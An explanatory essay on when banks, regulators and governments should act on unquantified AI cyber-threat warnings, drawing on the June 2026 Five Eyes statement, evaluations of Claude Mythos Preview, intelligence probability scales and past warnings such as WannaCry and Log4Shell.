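# When institutions should act on AI threat warnings that lack quantified evidence

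## What an unquantified AI warning is and who must respond to it

An unquantified AI warning is a claim that artificial intelligence has made some attack or accident more likely, with no probability, estimate of the loss or record of past cases. Banks, hospitals, regulators and governments receive such warnings from security agencies, AI companies and researchers, and must decide what to do without the numbers. A prominent example is *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page statement dated 22 June 2026 from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group made up of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its six signatories included the heads of the national cyber security centres of Australia (Stephanie Crowe), Canada (Rajiv Gupta), New Zealand (Catriona Robinson) and the United Kingdom (Richard Horne). The other two were Nick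 Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and David Imbordino, who directs cyber security at the US National Security Agency.

### The statement of 22 June 2026

The agencies' central prediction concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. They expect these models to outrun the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they write. They then ask the leaders of organisations to do five things:

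1. Reduce the attack surface, by limiting access to systems and disconnecting those that outsiders have no need to reach.
2. Install security updates faster, because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack.
3. Deal with legacy systems, including those that no longer receive support.
4. Control more tightly who can log in to critical systems, with strong authentication and regular reviews of permissions.
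5. Prepare for incidents in advance, by testing response plans, training teams and assuming that some attackers will get in.

The agencies concede that these actions "are not new" but say they "are now urgent". CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* pointed out that the guidance has been largely the same for decades.

The Five Eyes statement contains no probability, loss estimate or example of an attack. *Five Eyes on AIs*, a note from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, observed that it names no model, and CyberScoop found no specific reference to secret or classified sources. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) called the warning "light on details" and placed it in the context of officials' growing concern about Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

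Journalists made firmer claims than the agencies did. Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, reported for CNN that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away. CyberScoop wrote that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to reach the general public within the year. The agencies themselves gave "months" as the timescale for a transformation but did not describe what would count as one, so nobody can check afterwards whether they were right.

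### Four assertions in one warning

An AI-assisted attack costs a bank money only if an AI system can do the work, someone intends to use it, the bank has a weakness the attacker can reach, and the intrusion causes damage. Someone who issues a warning may be claiming any of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. A capability warning claims that an AI system can do something harmful, or will soon be able to. It is not evidence that anyone is doing it.

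| Assertion | The agencies' words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A capability exists | Models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" | Which models, doing what, and on whose test |
| Someone intends to use it | "Adversaries are already using AI to move faster and more effectively" | Which adversaries, against whom, how often |
| Targets are exposed | "Unsupported systems are easy targets" | How many such systems a given reader has |
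| A loss of some size will follow | "Breaches will occur" | How many, how costly, and how many more than before |

The joint statement forecasts AI's capabilities, but individual agencies went further. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), published a day later, says frontier AI can already find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* does name Claude Mythos and credits it with finding flaws on its own, writing code to exploit flaws still unknown to the vendor, and orchestrating attacks in several stages. Two months earlier, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) had said that finding and exploiting a flaw "reportedly" takes hours instead of months. Readers can therefore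 find some grounds for the capability claim, but only outside the joint statement.

Attackers' intent is harder to establish. The agencies say attackers are already using AI, which is credible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, cites a developer's account of an intrusion in which the attacker used the developer's models to automate 80–90% of the effort. But attackers' use of today's models does not show what they will do with the models the agencies predict, or that attacks have become more common. The report concludes that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks, but that its effect on their frequency "remains unknown", partly because better detection would also raise the number of attacks recorded. Its evidence ends in December 2025, so it does not cover the models that worried officials in June.

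The claim about exposure has the best support because each reader can test it. A bank, for example, can count its unsupported servers without knowing anything about AI.

The claim about loss has the least quantified evidence. Breaches occurred before anyone had a frontier model, so a bank needs to know how many more to expect. Two days after the joint statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) added that AI sometimes leaves defenders only hours to react where they used to have days or weeks, and that it makes attacks more likely to succeed. A bank can compare those hours with its own response times, but the Centre gave no figure for how much more likely attacks are to succeed.

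### What the missing numbers would do

An unquantified warning most obviously lacks a base rate, which is how often such an event happens in comparable cases, before taking the particular warning into account. Without a base rate, "more likely" means very little. Most institutions can still take no action if the chance of a once-in-a-thousand-years event doubles, but probably not if the event already happens every other year.

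An institution can make two kinds of error. One is a false alarm, which is a warning followed by no event, and the other is a miss, which is an event that nobody warned of or whose warning nobody acted on. When people respond to a real threat and prevent the event, the result looks just like a false alarm from outside. A bank that patches its systems after the June statement and suffers no breach cannot tell from that fact alone whether the patches prevented one or the warning was a false alarm.

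Economists distinguish risk from uncertainty. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, argued that a business can cope with unpredictable events if it knows the probability of each outcome, because the losses average out over many ventures and can be treated as a fixed cost. This is risk, and an insurer can cover it. Under uncertainty, nobody can know the probability (*Frank Hyneman Knight*, The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics). Ordinary card fraud is close to risk, since a bank sees a great many cases every year. An attack by a kind of model that did not exist last year is much closer to uncertainty.

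An institution that lacks a probability can still have relevant knowledge, which the distinction can obscure. Knight described the usual position as "neither entire ignorance nor complete and perfect information, but partial knowledge". He also noted that anyone who acts to change the future must infer both what would happen without the action and what difference the action would make. Arguments about AI warnings tend to focus on the first inference, but a bank often knows much more about the second because it concerns the bank's own systems.

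### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues identify several causes, including that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, that developers keep much of what they know private, and that major legislation takes years while the best systems improve from month to month.

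The dilemma affected the first edition of the same review. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, but before the review appeared in January, OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3 that beat every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, added a note telling readers to bear the new results in mind, and warned that policymakers would often have to decide "without having a large body of scientific evidence available".

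This seems right as a description, but it is an incomplete guide to action because it treats acting and waiting as if each were a single option. The harm from acting too early depends almost entirely on the action. A hospital that tests its backups before it needs to loses some staff time, while a government that withdraws a model too early takes a tool away from everyone using it, including defenders.

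### Who is deciding

A firm protecting itself is in the simplest position. It pays for its own measures and keeps most of the benefit, though a bank's customers share the loss if the bank fails. It can inspect its own systems and undo most of what it does, but it usually cannot test the claim about the AI. Its protective measures also carry some risk. The Canadian guidance advises organisations to spend less time testing updates before installing them, which shortens their exposure but makes it more likely that a faulty update breaks something.

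A regulator or other authority decides for other organisations, either by passing a warning on or by imposing a duty. Canada's investment regulator, CIRO, passed one on in its *Cybersecurity Alert*, which told firms that frontier AI doesn't change the principles of risk management but may leave much less time to apply them. CISA imposed a duty in June 2026, when it cut the time government officials have to fix serious vulnerabilities to three days, according to UC Today's *Five Eyes Warning*. The organisations under such a rule bear most of the cost of complying with it, and a mistake in the rule affects all of them at once. But an authority that collects incident reports from many organisations can estimate the base rate of incidents better than any single firm can.

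Governments can also restrict the technology. On 12 June, ten days before the joint statement, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company shut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CyberScoop reported that older Anthropic models and open-source Chinese ones already had the capabilities that persuaded the administration to act. If so, the controls did little to hinder attackers, who had substitutes, and considerably restricted lawful users. Bengio and colleagues point out that defenders often need the same methods attackers use to find flaws, so broad restrictions can slow defence. A government considering a restriction therefore needs evidence about what attackers would use instead, which the June statement does not address.

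An AI developer has evidence that others lack, because it knows how its models did on internal tests and may have stronger models than any it has released. It can publish what it knows, delay a release, or give defenders access first, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through its Trusted Access for Cyber Program. But a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a competitor that does not. The Canadian Centre takes part in Glasswing, so at least one of the agencies behind the June statement may have seen evidence that the public has not. This is some reason to give the statement more weight than its text alone justifies, though outsiders cannot tell how much more.

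### Five responses, and the order of the decisions

Whoever is deciding has five possible responses to a warning:

- Ignore it: change nothing, and set no date to look again. For plenty of warnings this is correct.
- Watch: fix in advance an observation that would start, strengthen or end a response (a trigger), and look out for it.
- Investigate: spend time or money to learn something specific, such as how many unsupported systems the organisation runs or how quickly a supplier patches.
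- Buy general protection: measures that help against many threats, such as fast patching, access control, backups and rehearsed recovery. The five actions in the June statement belong here; whether they would be worth their cost if the threat never came is a separate question.
- Apply a targeted countermeasure: one that helps only, or mainly, if the threat comes in the form predicted. The Canadian guidance suggests cryptographic checks on internal messages, to defeat AI-driven impersonation. An export control on a particular model is another example.

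An institution can combine these responses. For example, a bank might start patching faster immediately, count its legacy systems this month, and wait until a comparable bank is attacked before buying anything specific to AI.

Different responses also call for different amounts of confidence. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, argues that responding to a warning often takes less confidence than interpreting it. Phua wants commanders to ask whether a response is visible to others, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to unwind, and whether it narrows later options. Phua worries that a precaution can look like preparation for war and so change the crisis. A bank can tighten its passwords on little evidence because doing so provokes nobody. An export control should require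 much more evidence because it is visible, hard to unwind and likely to draw a reaction from companies and other governments.

The decisions have a natural order, and an institution that follows it can often stop early. It first establishes which of the four assertions the source is making, how the source could know, and what evidence supports each. Next it looks to earlier warnings of the same kind for a base rate. Then it calculates the break-even probability, the probability of the threat at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost. This calculation doesn't require a forecast of the threat. If even the sceptics' estimate is above the break-even probability, the measure is worth taking and nobody has to settle the exact probability. If people cannot agree on any probability, they need a rule for choosing without one.

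The institution then decides when to act and how to divide its budget between general protection and targeted countermeasures. Both decisions depend on whether better information will arrive before the damage does. Finally, it records its triggers for action and its reasons. If nothing happens, this record can help staff tell a false alarm from a threat they averted, and leaves them less excuse to dismiss the next warning.

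## Reading a warning: the claim, the source and the evidence

Intelligence services have rules for how their analysts may state a claim, and readers of a warning can turn those rules into questions. The US rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually called ICD 203. It requires analysts to describe their sources' access and possible bias, distinguish information from assumptions, and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. AI companies, security vendors and universities have no such duty, so readers of their warnings have to ask for this information.

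### A reading procedure

1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out false. The restatement needs an event, a date and a way of telling whether the event happened. "AI will transform cyber attacks" has none of these. "By the end of 2027 a bank in this country will report a breach that an AI system carried out from start to finish" has all three.
2. Mark what the source observed and what it inferred. A test result is an observation. What criminals will do with the same model next year is an inference, even if both stand in one sentence.
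3. Ask what the source knows that the reader cannot. Secret intelligence or access to an unreleased model deserves weight, but only on the matters it bears on. A developer's test results, for instance, are little guide to what attackers plan.
4. Ask what the source gains if people believe it. A vendor gains customers, and a security agency protects itself from blame for staying silent. A motive doesn't make a claim false. But a source that would have issued the warning whether or not it was true has told the reader nothing by issuing it.
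5. Look up the source's earlier warnings and how they fared.
6. Look for evidence from someone independent, meaning someone who collected it separately and could have published the opposite result. Ten news articles about one press release are one piece of evidence.

The reader restates the claim first because otherwise evidence for a modest version of it gets treated as support for an alarming one. But the restatement is in the reader's words, so a failed prediction counts against the source only if the source would have accepted that wording.

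### Turning words into ranges

Some official warnings express probabilities in words. In the UK, the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) defines those words with a "probability yardstick", which its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. ICD 203 has its own scale for US analysts.

| UK term | UK range | Nearest US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
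| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

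The same word can mean different things in the United States and Britain. "Unlikely" can mean a probability as high as 45% in American usage, but only up to about 35% in British usage. "Realistic possibility" is also easy to underrate, since it means at least 40%.

Both countries treat confidence separately from likelihood. PHIA has analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how sound the basis for a judgement is and how easily new information could change it. "Likely, with low confidence" still means a 55–75% probability, but the reader should expect that figure to change.

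The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the British yardstick in its 7 May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The assessment's main judgements convert as follows.

| Judgement for the period to 2027 | NCSC's term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of intrusion more effective, so threats become more frequent and intense | Almost certainly | About 95% or more |
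| AI-enabled intrusion tools reach a wider range of states and other groups | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |

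The vaguest claim has the highest probability. The first judgement, that attacks will "almost certainly" become more frequent, would be true whether their frequency rose by 1% or tenfold, so a bank learns almost nothing from it about its losses.

The NCSC's 40–50% range for critical systems becoming more vulnerable is conditional on defences lagging. If a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that defences will lag, the probability of both is 0.7 × 40% to 0.7 × 50%, or about 28–35%. Quoting the NCSC's range without its condition would overstate this probability.

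A bank that leaves such an attack out of its plan because the NCSC called it "unlikely" would be ignoring a chance of between one in four and one in three. If the attack did happen in 2027, that would not prove the NCSC wrong, because events with a 30% probability should happen about three times in ten. Only a long run of judgements can show whether the events a source calls "unlikely" happen about 30% of the time.

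The NCSC's record is hard to assess for a different reason. In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. By the end of 2025 the International AI Safety Report still called AI's effect on the frequency of attacks unknown. Nobody can show whether the forecast was right, and the next one will have the same problem unless the NCSC says how it would measure an increase.

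### How differently readers take the same word

A scale helps only if readers use it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each with a term from ICD 203. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought its writers meant. Among those who saw only the words, the ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average, and about two in five best guesses fell outside the official range. Putting the figures in brackets beside the word raised the overlap to 66%. A link to a table of the figures raised it only to 39%, since fewer than half of the participants given the link clicked it. Agreement was worst for "unlikely", the word the NCSC used for the chance of fully automated attacks.

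Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure was too harsh. A participant who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, although that range lies wholly inside the official 55–80%. When they re-analysed the data without that penalty, agreement rose to 51% for words alone and 82% for words with figures. Without the figures, about half of the average reader's range still lay outside the official one.

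People agree less about words that are on neither scale. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, an older article on the CIA's website, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible" or many verb forms. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 AI models the same kind of question. The models put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% in a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. People's answers tend to cluster near zero or near 50%. An employee who asks a chatbot what a "possible" attack means may therefore get a higher figure than most colleagues would have given.

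Anyone who passes on a warning inside an organisation should write the source's probability range next to a word such as "likely". If the source used no scale, it is better to ask what the word meant than to pick a number for it.

### Claude Mythos Preview: the claim and the source

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview and a scheme for giving defenders access to it. The company did not plan to make the model generally available. The announcement is a good test of the procedure because it mixes observations, forecasts and product information.

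Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all of them without human steering. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three examples that the maintainers had since fixed, among them a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. These are observations, at least for Anthropic. The rest is inference: that it "will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", that the consequences "could be severe", and that attacks could become much more frequent and destructive. Anthropic attached no probability or date to these inferences. PHIA tells British analysts to mark judgements that rely exclusively on assumptions. Anthropic's forecast of proliferation rests on only slightly more than assumptions, since it appeals to the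 rate of AI progress.

A reader could restate the announcement as two claims. The first is that Mythos Preview can attack a company's network from start to finish without human help, and that earlier models cannot. The second is that by April 2027 a model available to anyone will match it on the same tests. The date is arbitrary, but without one the forecast could never be proved wrong.

In April the public could not see most of the evidence. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, noted that 99% of the flaws had yet to be addressed and that Anthropic had not said how many had been validated. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, which works like a document's fingerprint. The hash reveals nothing by itself, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match it. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried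 Mythos*, a sceptical blog post, criticised the 244-page technical report on the model for omitting the number of flaws, their severity breakdown and the false-positive rate. The need to keep unfixed flaws secret is a good reason to withhold their details, but it doesn't explain withholding a false-positive rate.

Anthropic stood to gain from the announcement, which presented the model as the best yet on a variety of coding tasks and listed the price participants would pay once their free credits ran out. But Anthropic also gave up general sales of its strongest model and committed up to $100 million in usage credits, though credits for its own product cost it less than their face value. The list of partners is more persuasive, because Google, a direct competitor, had access and could have found out quickly if the claim was unfounded. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days,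 which gave readers a date on which to check.

### What independent testers found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the best early check. AISI gave the model two kinds of test. One used "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

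The harder test was a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

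The networks were also easier to attack than real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

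AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a later test of a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, still on undefended networks. AISI had estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. Readers should therefore expect any such test to be out of date within a few months.

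There is less evidence about defended networks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks associated with the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that frontier systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks. But they were still far from reliable from end to end, varied a lot between runs and left warning signs when they met defences. The consultancy Booz Allen later ran several models against a defended network and scored them on what could be proved from the network's logs. Only Claude Mythos reached the end, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. It would be unwise to assume that defences stop such a model, though a single test network cannot show how often they would fail.

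### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The sharpest public argument was over how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* on 11 June 2026. The paper made the argument easier to settle by distinguishing between finding flaws in software and exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into something that works in an attack.

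Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploitation ability. On its index of about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos Preview stood about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 stood about three months ahead. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. One of these was Anthropic's own, but another was AISI's. The jump also fits the developer's concerns. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had concerned them most.

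Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. The increase may reflect a better model, but it may also reflect the up to $100 million of credits that Anthropic was handing out for this kind of search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had funded the search.

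Several of the sceptics' points support this reading. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one low-severity flaw and four false positives from Mythos Preview, and their lead saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good. But the curl result is ambiguous, because if those tools had already caught nearly every flaw, even a much better model would have found very little. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false positives and better judgement of severity, which would still save people a lot of work.

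Other sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and had launched without a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which would hide any gap. A launch without a catastrophe is evidence about whether attackers used a model and how much damage they did, but only weak evidence about what the model can do.

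The complaint about missing counts is still partly justified. The rise in recorded vulnerabilities shows that people found many real flaws that spring, but it doesn't show how many of them Mythos Preview helped find, or how many of the "thousands" Anthropic reported turned out to be real.

The tests give a bank strong evidence on one of the four assertions a warning can make. They show that the model could exploit flaws considerably better than its predecessors and could take over weakly defended networks from the inside. They provide no evidence about how many attackers would get such a model, whether those attackers would choose banks, or how much a successful attack would cost. A bank with unsupported servers and slow patching has more reason to worry than a better-run one.

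### The 80% ransomware figure

A warning isn't better supported just because it contains a number, though readers often treat it that way. A working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management is an example. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI drove 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks (attacks in which criminals demand payment, typically for unlocking a victim's data) in 2023 and 2024, or 2,272 of 2,811.

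The 2,272 is the total number of attacks by eight criminal groups that Siegel and colleagues labelled as users of AI, from LockBit with 815 down to Funksec with 74. They counted every attack by each group, so if LockBit had used a chatbot once to polish an email, all 815 of its attacks would have counted. The figure therefore measures how much ransomware came from groups with that label. It would have been the same whether the share of attacks that used AI was close to zero or, if the remaining groups used it too, close to 100%.

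Several steps of the procedure would have caught this. Restating the claim as "AI played a part in four out of five attacks" leads a reader to ask how anyone could tell, and Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reported that critics could not work out how the researchers had established it. Checking for motive would have shown that two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a security company, and that the paper recommended that executives adopt AI-powered defences.

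Independent evidence suggested otherwise. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who said that incident responders still saw attackers getting in by familiar means, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Attackers may still have used AI somewhere in their work, but this is hard to reconcile with AI "driving" most attacks. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, and MIT Sloan withdrew it. A sound estimate of AI's role would require examining a sample of individual attacks for signs of AI and reporting how often the evidence was inconclusive.

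## Estimating a base rate from earlier warnings

When a warning comes without a probability, an institution can estimate a rough one from the record of similar warnings. In this method, called reference-class reasoning, the institution chooses a group of comparable past cases and uses the share that turned out a certain way as its first estimate for the new case. Psychologists call this the outside view. A bank taking the outside view of the June 2026 statement would ask how often serious harm had followed urgent warnings from security agencies. The inside view works from the details of the case, so the bank would instead study what frontier models can do.

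### How to count

1. Define the class in writing before looking up how any of the cases ended.
2. List every case that fits, ideally from an archive that recorded the warnings when they came out.
3. Decide what counts as the event, and by when it must happen.
4. Sort the cases into borne out, not borne out and undecidable. A case is undecidable if the response may well have prevented the event, or if nobody kept the records that would settle it.
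5. Work out the share twice, first treating every undecidable case as not borne out and then treating every one as borne out. State both figures.

The first step comes first because people who already know the endings tend to find reasons why the awkward cases don't belong.

Seven well-known warnings, five about cyber attacks and two about AI, can illustrate how to estimate a base rate. The event being counted is serious harm on roughly the scale warned of, within about a year. None of the seven warnings included a probability.

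### Conficker, 2009

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. It began infecting Windows machines in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Researchers then found that from 1 April 2009 a new version would look for instructions on a daily list of 50,000 web domains, up from 250. Nobody knew what the instructions would be. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, quotes one researcher's worst case, an attack that could disrupt "not just countries, but the Internet itself".

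Microsoft urged its customers to install the patch, update their security software and clean infected machines. Meanwhile, the Conficker Working Group, a volunteer coalition of companies and researchers, began blocking the domains.

Microsoft's *April 1, 2009 and Conficker* (2009) reported no new attacks on 1 April and reminded customers that the risk would not end that day. About a week later, the worm's author used it to install a spam program and fake anti-virus software. Millions of machines were still infected a year later, but the attack on infrastructure never happened. Nobody added up the cost of the response. By late March the coalition's mailing list had at least 300 people, and many members worked unpaid on nights and weekends.

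The warning cannot be classified as right or wrong. Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought that blocking domains had kept the malware's author from controlling the infected machines, but they were judging their own work. The newest version could also pass instructions directly between infected machines, which blocking domains could not stop. The author used that route for the fake anti-virus software and could presumably have used it for something worse, but most infected machines ran older versions without it.

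### WannaCry, 2017

In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body in England, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospital trusts to install it. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts. It locked 34 out of devices, and the other 46 mostly shut down systems as a precaution or lost access to data they shared with an infected trust. The attack also infected 595 GP practices. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and five hospitals diverted emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption would have been worse if a security researcher had not stopped the program that evening.

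Responding to the alerts would have been fairly easy, because most of the infected devices ran a supported version of Windows and needed only the patch. Older equipment, such as some MRI scanners, was harder to protect, because trusts could not update it themselves and would have had to disconnect it from the network. The National Audit Office could not give a figure for the cost of the disruption, because the Department of Health did not know it.

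This warning proved correct, but it also counts as a miss for the infected trusts, which had been told what to do and had not done it. The Department had no formal way of checking whether trusts had acted on an alert. NHS Digital had inspected the cyber security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve.

### BlueKeep, 2019

BlueKeep was a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. In June 2019 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that potentially millions of machines were still vulnerable and that it was "likely only a matter of time" before attack code became widely available. CISA's *Microsoft Operating Systems BlueKeep Vulnerability* said an attack could spread the way WannaCry had. CIO Dive reported that the NSA advised companies to install the patch, block the relevant port at their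 firewalls, and turn Remote Desktop off where they did not need it.

Attackers eventually exploited the flaw, but no attack like WannaCry followed. An unsigned catalogue entry, *CVE-2019-0708*, attributes this to the difficulty of writing reliable attack code, which had to manipulate the computer's memory precisely, in ways that differed between versions of Windows. If so, the main obstacle was this difficulty rather than patching, so the warning was not borne out. But the source is weak, and faster patching may have helped. There is no reliable total for what the response cost.

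### Log4Shell, 2021

Log4j is a free component for recording what a program does, and developers have built it into thousands of other programs. In December 2021, a flaw in it called Log4Shell became public. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Jen Easterly, director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, called it one of the most serious she had seen in her career. It scored 10.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, but even this warning included no probability of an attack. CISA told federal civilian agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks.

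Seven months later, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reported that exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted. The Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, though it had heard of several ransomware incidents.

The Board was rightly cautious about this finding, because no authoritative source tracked exploitation, many organisations did not record it, and most reporting was voluntary. Attempts were easy to count but hard to interpret, because researchers looking for vulnerable machines produced much of this kind of traffic. The internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts a second five days after the disclosure. One company estimated that 57% of the activity it saw in the first week came from known malicious actors, while another attributed a high volume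 of the early attempts to security firms and researchers.

A single federal department spent 33,000 hours on the response, about 18 years of full-time work for one person. The Cyber Safety Review Board said such efforts delayed other important work, including fixes for other flaws. Nobody can say whether the flaw was less dangerous than experts thought or whether defenders patched systems before attackers could exploit them, because there was so much patching and so few records.

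### Shields Up, 2022

CISA's "Shields Up" campaign warned about an attacker's intentions rather than a particular flaw. As Russia prepared to invade Ukraine, the agency urged every American organisation to get ready for cyber attacks. In a notice reprinted in HSToday's *Shields Up*, it admitted that there were no "specific credible threats to the U.S. homeland" but said that Russia might escalate. President Biden was blunter on 21 March 2022, when he said of Russia's capacity for cyber attacks that "it's coming", according to The Quint.

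The advice was mostly ordinary good practice, such as securing remote access and patching known flaws. Peterson (2022), who writes about the security of industrial systems, complained that organisations had needed most of these measures long before the crisis and would need them after it. In his view, only the advice to look harder for intrusions and to report smaller incidents related to the heightened threat. Peterson also asked Easterly when the shields would come down, and she suggested that they might never come down entirely, so whoever does the count has to choose a time limit themselves.

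Brandon Wales, a senior CISA official, later said that the attacks did not materialise, Utility Dive reported. He credited the work of government and industry, but also Russia's decisions about what it was "willing to do right now". Officials had little evidence of attacks that defences had stopped. In October 2022, at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Collaboration in the Age of Hybrid Warfare*, Easterly mentioned a rise in scanning, and the head of the NSA replied that they saw scanning all the time. Easterly called a wave of attacks on airport websites "a nuisance, at best".

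Preparation seems to have worked in Ukraine, where Russia did attack. CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine* credits it with deflecting many operations. But this doesn't show whether Russia ever tried anything comparable in the United States, so we can't tell whether the Shields Up warning was correct either. CISA gave hundreds of briefings to thousands of people and organisations, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA 2022 Year in Review highlights national effort*, but how much those organisations then spent is unknown.

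### Two warnings about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and declined to release the full version. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a small version first and larger ones over the following months, and urged other developers to consider doing the same. In August two computer scientists published their own copy, which was about the same size as the full model. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

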